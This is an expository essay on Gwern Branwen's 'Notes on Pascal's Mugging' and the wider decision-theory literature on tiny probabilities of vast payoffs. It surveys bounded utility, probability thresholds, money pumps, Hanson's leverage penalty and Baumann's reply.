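# Gwern Branwen's "Notes on Pascal's Mugging"

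## The mugger's offer and what Gwern's notes are

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. A stranger asks for a small sum and promises an enormous reward in return. The agent thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but there is still a tiny probability of the reward, and the stranger can make the promised reward as large as he likes. An agent that follows the standard rule of rational choice multiplies the value of the reward by its probability, so it pays if the promise is big enough. Most people who hear the story think the agent should keep its money, but it is hard to find the step in the reasoning that went wrong.

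The name refers to Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes belief in God the better bet. Unlike the wager, the mugging works even with a finite reward. The essayist Gwern Branwen began *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* on a personal website in 2009. Gwern considers several remedies and favours assigning the mugger's promise a probability that shrinks in proportion to the size of the reward.

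### The rule the mugger exploits

Gwern starts from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the classic statement of the view that a rational agent picks the act that best fulfils its goal. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent takes each act, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. The total is the act's expected utility (Gwern mostly writes "expected value"), and the agent picks the act with the highest total.

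Gwern's example is a fair coin flip that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The flip is worth $1 on average, since heads contributes $3 (half of $6) and tails contributes −$2 (half of −$4). Declining is worth nothing, so the agent should accept.

Gwern offers several reasons to trust the rule. It is simple, and it keeps people out of casinos and lotteries. Over many trials, the average result approaches the expected value, by the law of large numbers. If we imagine a separate agent for every possible outcome, the agents end up with the most total wealth when they all follow the rule. More cautious agents would turn down favorable coin flips and finish poorer.

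These are good reasons to take the coin flip, but much weaker reasons to take long shots. The law of large numbers only helps if there are enough trials for the rare outcome to occur, and nobody lives through enough for a chance of one in a quadrillion (a million billion). The imaginary crowd of agents still comes out ahead in total, but one agent holds all the winnings and the rest are poorer than when they began.

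### A threat against 3^^^^3 people

The problem gets its name from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had discussed a variant with the researcher Peter de Blanc and two others in the summer of 2006. He had no satisfactory answer and hoped that a philosopher reading the blog might offer one.

In this version the stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The number is in Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, with carets for the arrows. A single arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it. Two arrows give a tower of exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 levels tall.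 Four arrows can be explained with a sequence that begins with 3, in which each later entry is a tower of threes whose height equals the previous entry. The second entry is 3^^3 and the third is 3^^^3. The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, is the entry at position 3^^^3.

Yudkowsky needs a number like this because his target is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor that treats each hypothesis as a computer program and favours short programs. A hypothesis's prior, its probability before any evidence arrives, depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit of length halves the prior, but the time and memory the program needs to run do not affect it. A program that computes 3^^^^3 is short, and adding another arrow barely lengthens it while making the number vastly larger. The size of a promise or threat can therefore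 grow much faster than its prior shrinks.

The rest of the mugger's story does take many bits to specify. For the threat to be real, our world has to be a simulation, on a machine that can simulate arbitrarily large computations, and the mugger has to be in touch with an operator outside it. Yudkowsky grants that this makes the probability exponentially smaller than the plain English suggests. But the penalty is fixed, so the mugger can outweigh it by threatening more victims. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible (a few million), and then a 1. A tower of only four threes, 3^3^3^3, has about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by that probability removes only a few million of them.

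Some readers objected in the comments that refusing to pay might just as easily save the victims as doom them, so the two possibilities cancel. That reply works quite well against Pascal's original wager, because for every god who rewards believers one can imagine another who rewards only atheists, and infinite stakes are all the same size. With finite stakes, the possibilities cancel only if they balance exactly. If the mugger's words make his threat even very slightly more likely than its opposite, the difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 outweighs everything else, and one commenter pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

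Yudkowsky worried about a machine that reasoned this way. An AI built on a workable approximation of Solomonoff induction would lack the reflex that makes a person laugh at the mugger and walk on, and it would act on the result of the multiplication even if that meant risking the Earth. Yudkowsky trusted his own refusal more than the calculation, but he could not formalize the reason for it.

### From a threat to an offer

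The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a promised reward. His piece is a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis* between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger instead offers to take the wallet now and bring back double its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and refuses ten times the contents too. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep a promise. Pascal says "1 in a 1,000", so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the wallet holds 10 livres, and that the man is much less likely to come back with 20,000 livres than with 100.

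So the mugger changes the currency. Pascal measures utility in happy days of life, on a scale with no upper limit, and for him 2,000 such days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. The mugger claims magic powers that can supply any finite number of them. Pascal's credence (the probability he assigns) that the powers exist is one in a quadrillion. His credence that the mugger both has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant, is one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day. At those odds a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be an exactly fair trade, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

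1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. Oddly, he had lowered his odds as the mugger promised more livres, but he gave a single probability for all promises of happy days before hearing any of them. Gwern spends much of the notes on whether Pascal was entitled to do that.

Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with the name in a footnote, but his version leaves out the AI, the program lengths and the arrow notation. He also rules out infinity as the source of the problem. When Pascal wonders whether he is confused about infinity, the mugger assures him that his own powers are strictly finite.

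### Gwern's version and the money-pump charge

Gwern credits the scenario to Bostrom and retells it in ordinary prose, with an unnamed agent and different figures. The agent puts the odds of the mugger honoring any deal at one in a quadrillion. The mugger asks for 20 now and promises 100 quadrillion tomorrow. The promise has an expected value of 100, so the agent expects a net gain of 80. Gwern calls the units money but means them as a stand-in for utility. Nobody could pay out 100 quadrillion dollars, and an extra dollar matters little to a rich person. But each extra unit of utility counts as much as the last, because utility already measures how much an outcome matters to the agent.

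Gwern writes that "we seem to have a money pump or a Dutch Book", a deal that leaves the agent worse off and that the mugger can repeat until the agent is broke. Strictly, a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however events turn out, although each bet looks acceptable to the person taking it. A money pump produces a sure loss through trades instead. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original fruit and three fewer pennies.

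The mugger's deal doesn't fit either description. The agent believes there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger delivers, which would leave it fantastically better off, but a loss is nearly certain. Suppose the agent owns 20,000 units and accepts the deal 1,000 times in one evening, before any payment is due and so before it can learn from the mugger's failure to pay. If each deal has its own independent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about one in a trillion. If they all depend on whether this one man has the powers he claims, it stays at one in a quadrillion. Gwern's charge is correct if "money pump" is used more loosely to mean a series of deals that the agent finds acceptable but that almost certainly ruins it.

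The looser charge also proves less. A strict money pump shows that an agent is irrational by its own standards, because the agent can see that it will end up with less whatever happens. The mugged agent sees that it will almost certainly end up with less, and it considers the remaining chance worth the money. Calling that irrational assumes that a vast but very unlikely gain should not outweigh a near-certain loss, which is the point in dispute.

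A better complaint is that anyone can easily use the mugger's trick. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post worried that anybody could steer such an agent with a few unfounded assertions and large enough numbers, and that people would find this out. Gwern makes the same point with examples of what the mugger could demand besides a wallet. The mugger could have the agent join his cult, spend its life searching the Bible for coded messages, or help him bomb buildings. An agent that any stranger can command is a poor ideal of rationality, even if its preferences are consistent.

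### A document in layers

Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography dates *Notes on Pascal's mugging* to December 23, 2009, and Gwern's own *'philosophy' directory* gives the same year. The date applies to the oldest part, a fairly conventional essay that argues in prose, without theorems or dialogue. It covers some background, the mugging and a series of possible fixes, and includes a list of references.

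Later material follows the references. It includes an argument against ignoring small probabilities and a bare link to the December 2008 archive of the SL4 mailing list. It also includes a comment beginning "While raking", which Gwern posted on the forum Less Wrong in August 2010, and a follow-up message to an unnamed correspondent. A passage on Kolmogorov complexity ends up resting on an intuition, and in it Gwern invites anyone who can handle the mathematics to take over. The last section, "Optimal Sequential Decision Making", contains only the word "TODO" and a pointer to a separate page on solving the mugging with dynamic programming. The *'philosophy' directory* dates that page to 2019.

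Gwern's opinion changes between the layers, so it matters which one a reader quotes. In the original essay, Gwern calls it "kind of strange" for a probability to fall in exact proportion to the size of the promise, and leaves the matter open. In August 2010, Gwern told another Less Wrong user that the essay was more or less abandoned for lack of a deeper reason to prefer that rule. In the follow-up message, Gwern gives a reason and declares the problem answered. The summary at the top of the page now presents the rule as the thesis of the whole page.

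Hardly anyone has responded to the notes. No academic paper appears to cite them, and Stafforini's entry seems to be their only outside listing. On Less Wrong, a few readers answered the argument from the raking comment, which is that nobody can compute the mugger's reliability in advance. They objected that the same reasoning would rule out every decision, and Gwern retreated to the claim that it rules out only perfect ones. The two works Gwern was building on have drawn far more response. More than a hundred later forum posts and comments link to Yudkowsky's post, and other philosophers have written sequels to Bostrom's dialogue. In one of them, Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger returns and uses research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential to swindle Pascal's descendant. Because the notes have had so little influence by comparison, any case for reading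 them has to rest on their arguments.

### Two problems in one

The most useful of those arguments may be Gwern's claim that the mugging mixes two separate problems. The first, about knowledge, is how an agent should assign a probability to an arbitrary claim, including one it hasn't heard yet. The mugger asks for the odds that his next statement will be true, the agent says 1 in n, and the mugger promises 1,000n. For any n, the promise has an expected value of 1,000. The second problem, about value, is how much a tiny chance of a huge payoff should count when the agent has good grounds for the probability it assigns.

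People can be reluctant to bet on a tiny chance of a huge payoff even when they know the odds. Suppose everyone understands the workings of a machine that charges 20 units and pays out 100 quadrillion with a probability of exactly one in a quadrillion. Nobody is lying or guessing at the odds, yet many people would hesitate to put in their last 20 units. Gwern eventually recommends a rule for setting probabilities, which has no bearing on the machine because its odds are already known. The first remedy Gwern considers does apply, because it leaves the probabilities alone and limits how much any outcome can be worth.

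## Limiting utility or ignoring tiny probabilities

### A limit of 20 billion

In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern calls an upper limit on value the simplest fix. The agent still multiplies probability by value, but it counts any reward above the limit as zero. With a limit of 20 billion, the mugger's offer of 100 quadrillion is worth nothing, so the agent keeps its 20. The mugger's best remaining offer is exactly 20 billion, which is worth more than 20 only if the agent's credence in him is above one in a billion (20 ÷ 20 billion). The agent's actual credence is a million times lower.

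Counting an oversized reward as zero is an odd way to limit utility, because the agent would then choose a single unit over a guaranteed 21 billion. Counting the reward as 20 billion works just as well, since the mugger's offer then has an expected value of 0.00002, still far below the price.

Gwern sees some appeal in a limit on utility. A mortal creature can feel only so much pleasure in its life, and another $100,000 would hardly have mattered to Bill Gates when he had $90 billion. But a theory of rationality should cover every agent, including an immortal one. Gwern imagines such an agent that reaches its limit after a million years and, since no action could add to its utility, decides to "simply cease moving & starve to death".

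Gwern also sees no good way to choose the limit. A designer might estimate how much pleasure an agent can feel in a century, but the estimate will be too low if someone later upgrades the agent. For a "rational Gandhi" who wants to lessen the suffering of all mankind, any limit could become too low as the population grows. The mugging works again if the limit is too high, and the agent stops before its work is finished if the limit is too low.

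The immortal agent is a problem only for a scale that stops dead. The usual bounded function approaches its limit without ever reaching it, for example:

u(x) = B(1 − e^(−x/s))

Here x is the amount of whatever the agent wants, B is the limit on utility, and s sets how quickly the curve flattens. Suppose B and s are both 20 billion, so that the utility of a small amount almost equals the amount itself. Then 20 billion units have a utility of about 12.6 billion, 40 billion units have about 17.3 billion, and 100 quadrillion units fall just short of 20 billion. The agent still refuses the mugger, but it always has a reason to act because more is always better.

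With this formula, an agent that already holds w units values every further gain or loss at e^(−w/s) times what it would have been worth when the agent had nothing. The factor is the same for gains and losses, so the agent ranks its options exactly as it did then, and it doesn't become apathetic either.

The smooth curve does not determine the limit B, but the agent's preferences can. A limit has meaning only relative to other things the agent values. If the agent would give up 20 units for a one-in-a-billion chance of the best imaginable outcome, but not for any smaller chance, its limit is 20 billion. For a person, the limit reflects what the person wants, and no upgrade to the nervous system makes it wrong. A designer still has to choose a limit, and Gwern is right that the choice matters. At a credence of one in a quadrillion, any limit comfortably above 20 quadrillion leaves the agent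 open to the mugger.

### Why some theorists want a limit

The mugging is not the only trouble with unbounded utility. The philosopher Vann McGee constructed a series of bets in 1999 that an agent with unbounded utility finds attractive one at a time, but that together guarantee a loss. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, gives the figures. The bets concern a fair coin, and the outcome depends on when it first lands tails:

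| | Tails on toss 1 (chance 1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss 4 (1/16) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 | 1 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 | 1 |

Bet 5 takes back the 80, and the series continues this way forever. Every bet is worth 1 on average, but an agent that accepts them all loses exactly 1 however the coin lands. Yudkowsky's post *Trust in Bayes* points out that every prize can be finite. The prizes only have to keep growing, which bounded utility rules out.

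The sure loss requires infinitely many bets. If the agent stops after 20, it has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 22 million, and otherwise it loses 1. This is a small Pascal's mugging, and an agent that accepts muggings has no reason to regret taking these bets.

In one puzzle from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003), a bank makes a man infinitely many offers within an hour. Each time, he receives ten numbered roubles and burns the lowest-numbered one he has. Every offer leaves him nine roubles richer, yet he ends the hour with none, because he has burned each rouble at some point. Bounded utility wouldn't help him, since a larger pile can always be worth slightly more. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore blame the infinite number of decisions. They call banning unbounded utility a "craven line of retreat", to keep as a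 last resort.

Kosonen (2022), *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes a money pump that is harder to dismiss because it involves only two decisions. It uses the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads and the prize is 2^n happy lives, where n is the number of flips. An agent with unbounded utility values this game above any prize it can actually give. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for a slightly improved game that gives 2^n + 1 happy lives. After seeing the result, it can pay $100 to exchange its prize for a new round of the ordinary game, and it always will. Because the agent foresees this and prefers the improved game to the ordinary game minus $100, it pays $50 beforehand to block the exchange. It could have avoided the exchange for free by declining it. Although the agent makes only two decisions, the game still has infinitely many possible prizes.

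Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that expected utility does not converge for a certain kind of agent with a computable, unbounded utility function, even before anyone offers it a bet. The agent considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far and gives each one a probability above zero. It evaluates an act by adding up probability times utility over all of these environments. The probabilities may shrink along the list of programs that compute the environments, but no faster than some computable function.

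The proof uses a sequence whose nth entry is the largest output of any of the first n programs that produce one. No computable function stays above this sequence. The probabilities have a computable lower bound, so for infinitely many environments, the utility multiplied by the probability is at least 1 in absolute value. The sum that defines expected utility therefore doesn't converge, even without a mugger, because the agent already considers these environments.

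de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If its utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of any policy is either infinite or undefined, and if there is no lower limit either, it is undefined. The abstract admits to "maybe one not-so-plausible assumption", which is that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. De Blanc compares this to caring about one's perception of family and friends and not about the people themselves.

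These theorems show that several assumptions conflict, and bounding utility is only one way to resolve the conflict. De Blanc calls it perhaps the simplest, but also mentions considering fewer environments or using an uncomputable utility function. Gwern comes to favour a prior that falls as the promised reward grows, and such a prior would violate the assumption about the computable floor.

### What a limit costs

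Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. The person accepts 50,000 trades, ends up with a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

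Someone who wants to avoid this has to refuse a trade at some point, however many years the devil adds, or deny that a series of improvements ends in something better. Beckstead and Thomas call the refusal "timid" and the willingness to accept every trade "reckless". An agent that maximises expected value is timid if it puts an upper limit on value and reckless if it doesn't.

Timidity has strange results even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life come very close to the limit on utility, and an agent must choose between two bets on a coin flip. One gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10^80 happy years on heads, but an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra years add almost nothing to utility, so the agent gives them up to avoid the extra second.

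A limit can also make the agent's choice depend on things it cannot change. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the records are false and the past was terrible. The exponential formula avoids this problem only when the past is known, because the agent then ranks its options the same way whatever has already happened. When the past is uncertain, and a good past puts the world 20s units higher, a small benefit counts about 485 million times as much if the records are false. Even if the chance of that is one in a million, the agent would choose an act that helps one person only if the records are false over an act that helps 400 people only if they are true.

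Kosonen points out that standard axioms for expected utility require a limit on utility, which makes bounded utility the orthodox view in decision theory. But bounded utility fits poorly with total utilitarianism, which values a population by the sum of everyone's well-being, and that sum can grow without limit. To keep utility bounded, the agent has to compress the sum, and Kosonen shows that it will then sometimes choose a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

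Suppose one plan gives two people 40 happy years each if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. Another gives the first person 39 years on heads and the second person 39 years on tails. Both people should prefer the first plan, since it gives each an even chance of 40 years instead of 39. But the first plan produces a total of either 80 years or none, while the second guarantees a total of 39. If the agent's utility scale flattens enough between 39 and 80, it picks the second plan. A realistic limit would be far higher, but the same thing happens with larger groups wherever the scale flattens.

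This is the serious form of Gwern's worry about the rational Gandhi. A limit on how much one's own pleasure matters may describe what a person wants, but it is much harder to accept that a stranger's life matters less because many other people are already living well.

### The twenty-sided die

The other way to respond without changing the estimate of the mugger's odds is to ignore them when they are small enough. Gwern objects to this by imagining a friend who treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. You offer him a bet on a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, you pay him a penny, and if it lands on 20, he pays you a "bazillion" dollars. The friend ignores the 20, expects only to win pennies, and agrees to play.

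In Gwern's example, you walk away with everything your friend owns "on the 5th roll", a number chosen for effect. The chance of at least one 20 in five rolls is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, and it takes 14 rolls before a 20 is more likely than not. The game is also not strictly a money pump, since the friend could stop early and keep his pennies.

Gwern adds that a lower threshold would not protect the friend, because the die can have more sides. That is correct in principle, but with a threshold of one in a quadrillion, you would need about 700 trillion rolls for an even chance of winning. At one roll a second, this would take about 22 million years, and the friend would collect about $7 trillion in pennies over that time.

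The friend's main problem is that his rule's answer depends on how he divides up the possibilities. If he treats 14 rolls as a single bet, his chance of ruin is above one half and he declines. If he treats each face of the die separately, each has a probability of exactly 1/20, so he has to ignore them all. Gwern exploits this in a nastier version of the game, where the friend wins on two of n faces and loses on the rest. If he counts the two winning faces as one outcome with probability 2/n, but each losing face as its own outcome with probability 1/n, then with a threshold of 1/n he ignores every loss and counts only the wins. On a thousand-sided die he would lose 99.8% of the time.

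Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having the agent rank the possible payoffs and add up probabilities from each end. The agent sets aside the extremes whose combined probability is below the threshold, using them only to break ties. This stops the thousand-sided trick because the losses add up to 99.8% no matter how finely the friend divides them.

The repair still leaves an abrupt change at the threshold. If a chance of creating 10^80 lives were just below the threshold and a chance of creating one life were just above it, an agent following the repair would not prefer the chance of creating 10^80 lives. The repair also doesn't rule out long shots. With a threshold of 0.00001, the agent would still give up any certain reward for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one.

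### Money pumps against a threshold

Unlike Gwern's die game, the exploitation that Kosonen (2024) describes in *Probability discounting and money pumps* is a money pump in the strict sense. Ignoring small probabilities violates Independence, the axiom that if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, with the rest of the gamble unchanged. The violation arises because the added chance can push a reward's probability below the threshold, so that it is ignored.

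Suppose an agent ignores anything less likely than one in a million. It prefers a 1-in-10,000 chance of $1 billion to a certain $1,000. It holds a raffle ticket with a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000, and a dealer promises that if the ticket wins, the agent may exchange the $1,000 for the chance at $1 billion. The agent knows it would accept. But before the raffle, its chance of getting the billion is only one in 10 million, which it ignores, so the exchange looks like giving up $1,000 for nothing. It pays the dealer ten cents to withdraw the offer, and is left with the same ticket and ten cents less.

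The agent could escape by deciding in advance to refuse the exchange and sticking to that decision later, when it would rather accept. Kosonen considers this reply, known as resolute choice, and several others, but still regards the Independence money pump as a difficult challenge. Agents with unbounded utility can also be money-pumped, through the St. Petersburg exchange, so the Independence money pump does not settle the matter in favour of unbounded utility. An agent with bounded utility that follows the standard axioms avoids both pumps but has the ethical drawbacks described above.

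### Where a threshold could lie

People who defend ignoring small probabilities usually mean that an agent should leave them out of its decisions, not that it should believe the events are impossible. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by Rethink Priorities, an organisation that researches how to direct charitable spending, reviews the main arguments. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that a person lives only once, and so has reason to avoid a choice that will very probably make that life go badly. Nicholas Smith argues that any practical rule needs some tolerance for error. A builder who wants a board 10.5 cm wide can accept one that is a couple of millimetres off, and a decision-maker can likewise disregard sufficiently unlikely outcomes.

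Monton finds his threshold by asking what he would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. In the dollar version, each possible flip adds $1 to the expected value, and he would pay $50. He must therefore be ignoring everything after the fiftieth flip, which puts his threshold between 1 in 2^50 and 1 in 2^51. Gwern's agent would still have to take the mugger seriously under this threshold, because it gives the mugger's claim a probability of one in a quadrillion, slightly more than 1 in 2^50. Bostrom's Pascal could ignore the mugger, because he puts the probability at one in 10 quadrillion.

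Other proposed thresholds vary widely. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that risks of one in a million are not small enough to ignore, since people routinely insure against them or try to prevent them. A recent post by the LessWrong user mhampton, *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, collects several lower candidates. Christian Tarsney's work on background uncertainty suggests a threshold of about one in a billion for practical purposes, below which it is permissible but not obligatory to ignore the long shot. Kaj Sotala proposes ignoring events that one would expect to happen less than once in a lifetime of similar gambles. mhampton objects that a bet unlikely to pay off in one lifetime might still pay off if many generations keep making it.

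The same difficulty arises among people alive at the same time. Rethink Priorities discusses a case from Richard Chappell in which an asteroid is about to destroy life on Earth. A billion people can each launch a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. Together they have about a 63% chance of success, but if everyone ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody launches.

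Rethink Priorities thinks the better argument for a threshold is that an agent's evidence is often too coarse to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero. The threshold then depends on the quality of the evidence, which makes it less arbitrary, though someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is enough. This argument does not apply to a machine with exactly known odds, like the one that pays out 100 quadrillion, and the missiles also pose a problem for it. If people are unsure how well the missiles work, rounding their chances down to zero could kill everyone, while rounding up wastes only some money. Rethink Priorities answers that people may act on the higher figure when one mistake is so much worse than the other.

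A mugger could say the same about his own promise, since missing out on 100 quadrillion is much worse than losing 20. Chappell avoids this by distinguishing the missiles, which have a known chance of working, from the mugger, whom the agent should find less credible the more he promises.

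## Whether the probability should depend on the promise

Almost as soon as the problem appeared, people began to suggest that a larger promise deserves less belief. On 21 October 2007 the economist Robin Hanson suggested, in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, that a stranger's claims about his powers have little to do with whether vast numbers of people get hurt. Only a few people can ever decide the fate of a vast crowd, because there must be a vast crowd for each person who does. So the more people the mugger says are at stake, the less likely it is that your five dollars determines what happens to them.

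In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern illustrates the idea with a mugger who threatens 20 quadrillion people. If the mugger is telling the truth, the agent has more influence than Hitler, Stalin, Napoleon and Mao combined, while none of the 20 quadrillion has met a mugger whose threat is real. The chance of being the one person who meets such a mugger is about 1 in 20 quadrillion, which offsets the size of the threat.

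But Hanson's rule counts people, so it doesn't cover Bostrom's mugger, who promises all 1,000 quadrillion happy days to Pascal. To cover that case, the rule would have to count days instead. In a life that long, very few evenings can decide all the days that follow, so Pascal should doubt that this evening is one of them.

### Global warming and infinite universes

Gwern's first objection to the rule that the chance of affecting X people starts at 1/X is that it makes people far too pessimistic about ordinary large problems. Humanity may well last for centuries or millennia, so a fix for global warming would affect billions or trillions of people not yet born. Under the rule, we should begin by believing that humanity's chance of doing anything about the climate is one in hundreds of billions, or even trillions. Gwern accepts some scepticism about politicians but thinks this is too much.

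Gwern also complains that the rule depends on cosmology. Suppose each person is responsible for ten others, each of whom is responsible for ten more, and so on. In a large finite population arranged like this, about 90% of people are in the bottom row and responsible for nobody, which is why great influence has to be rare. An infinite population needs no bottom row, so everyone can affect as many people as you like. Scientists have proposed infinite universes more than once, and Gwern doesn't want a theory of rationality to depend on whether they currently favor one.

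The climate objection is the weaker of the two, because it treats humanity as a single agent and leaves out the evidence we have about our own position. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, named Hanson's rule the leverage penalty and worked through a much larger case. Suppose the galaxies within our reach could one day support 10^80 centuries of life, and that the 100 billion people who have lived so far determine whether they do. Yudkowsky allows for about ten decisions of that importance in the history of any one life, so the prior chance of being among the deciders is about

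10^11 × 10 ÷ 10^80 = 10^−68

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so it takes about 226 bits to overcome this penalty. Our eyes send us roughly a megabit every second, so a look around the room can convince you that you are an early inhabitant of Earth, provided that few beings elsewhere have the same experience. For the climate, if the eight billion people alive today share responsibility for eight trillion later ones, the penalty is only a factor of about a thousand, which ten bits can overcome.

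### A hole in the sky

The penalty causes more trouble when the numbers are so large that no evidence could match them. In the Harry Potter books, a Muggle is a person without magic. Yudkowsky's Muggle is someone who cannot believe in magic even while watching it. Suppose a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10^100) for five dollars. You put the chance at one in a googolplex and refuse. He then tears open the sky, and people in the next street scream. You refuse again, because you would need more than 10^100 bits of evidence and no human brain can take in that many. It is always more likely that your neurons rearranged themselves by chance and made you hallucinate the whole scene.

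A few days later, a colleague at your physics institute shows you simple equations that exactly fit petabytes of telescope data on dark energy. They also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, so you have to reject the equations too.

Yudkowsky answers that the Muggle can stay unconvinced and still pay. Suppose the offer is 3^^^3 lives, the prior is 1 in 3^^^3, and the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. The Muggle's credence rises to a billion divided by 3^^^3. Multiplying that by 3^^^3 lives gives an expected billion lives, which is easily worth five dollars. The size of the promise cancels out, so the Muggle responds only to the strength of the evidence and would have paid just as readily for 3^^^4 lives.

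This fixes the agent's actions but not its beliefs. The agent hands over the money while still almost certain that it is wasted, and it still disbelieves the equations that fit all the data. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this. If he saw a burning hole in the sky, he would rather question the reasoning that produced such a tiny prior. An agent with limited computing power can misjudge its own priors, and it probably has if it sees billion-to-one evidence for something to which it had assigned a probability of 10^−100. The mugger can't get the same result by asking the agent to imagine the sky opening, because imagined evidence gives no reason to think the prior was wrong. Yudkowsky admits that he has not fully specified how an AI would revise its priors this way.

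The leverage penalty also has to be combined with the older penalty on complexity. Gwern writes as if exact cancellation were enough to defeat the mugger, but 3^^^3 lives at odds of 1 in 3^^^3 still come to one expected life, and five dollars is a very good price for a life. Yudkowsky imagines a buyer who haggles the mugger down to a penny for one five-hundredth as many lives. Worse, every possible promise contributes one expected life, so the total is infinite. If the agent also penalises the complexity of the mugger's story, the offer is no longer a bargain and the total should converge.

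Yudkowsky says less about infinite universes. He suggests that if the problem arises only with infinity, perhaps the fault lies with infinity. His account needs either a world with finitely many inhabitants or a way to divide a finite amount of "reality" among infinitely many, and he does not claim to know how such a division would work. He therefore does not fully answer Gwern's second objection.

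### Baumann's game

Hanson and Yudkowsky work out a probability after hearing the promise, whereas Bostrom's mugger asks Pascal for one beforehand. The philosopher Peter Baumann thinks Pascal should not have answered. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009), which directly follows Bostrom's dialogue in *Analysis*, begins with a game in which you and I each name a number and the higher one wins, but you have to go first. In a second version, you name n, I name m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, and so is the mugging, in which Pascal names odds of one in 10 quadrillion and the mugger then names 1,000 quadrillion days.

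In a 2010 Less Wrong post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a user objected to Baumann that the mugger would use the same magic to keep any promise, so Pascal's credence should depend on whether the magic is real, whatever the amount. Another user replied that if you thought there was one chance in 10^30 that the mugger would keep any promise he made, and he then promised to do an easy card trick, you would raise the chance to something like 0.8. This user argued that your first figure depended on what you thought he might promise, so you should revise it once you know the promise. The first user answered that a card trick doesn't need magic, while quadrillions of happy days do.

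The card trick shows that credence can vary with the promise. But Bostrom's mugger asks the narrower question of whether he has unlimited powers and will use them to do whatever he says. If Pascal gives that some fixed chance above zero, and hearing the promise doesn't lower it, then every promise is at least that likely to come true. A large enough promise will then always have a higher expected value than keeping the wallet. Baumann's reply works only if Pascal's credence has no such minimum.

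### Can the odds exist before the offer?

According to Gwern, Baumann calls it "extremely implausible" that the probability is independent of the promise but doesn't justify this further. Gwern tried to justify it by proving that no probability can exist before the offer. Gwern first points out that the mugger might claim anything, such as that a particular computer program eventually stops running or that the quadrillionth digit of some uncomputable number is 1, and no general method can settle every such claim. But people use probabilities for claims they cannot settle. An agent that cannot work out a binary digit can still give each of the two possible values a probability of one half.

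Gwern then narrows the question to a mugger who offers a random whole number of units. It seems every offer must have some chance of success, however small. There are infinitely many offers, so the agent's overall probability must be the sum of infinitely many positive terms. Gwern thinks the obvious totals are 1 and infinity, finds both ridiculous, and concludes that the offers cannot all have a positive chance.

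But infinitely many positive terms can have a total as small as you like. Suppose Pascal gives a chance of 10^−16 × 1/2 to the possibility that the mugger offers one unit and pays it, 10^−16 × 1/4 to the possibility that he offers two and pays, and so on, halving each time. Then:

10^−16 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 10^−16

The total is one in 10 quadrillion, the figure Bostrom's Pascal gives. A commenter in *Pascal's Mugging and Bayes*, another Less Wrong discussion, notes that the series can converge to any number if you divide up the probabilities in the right way.

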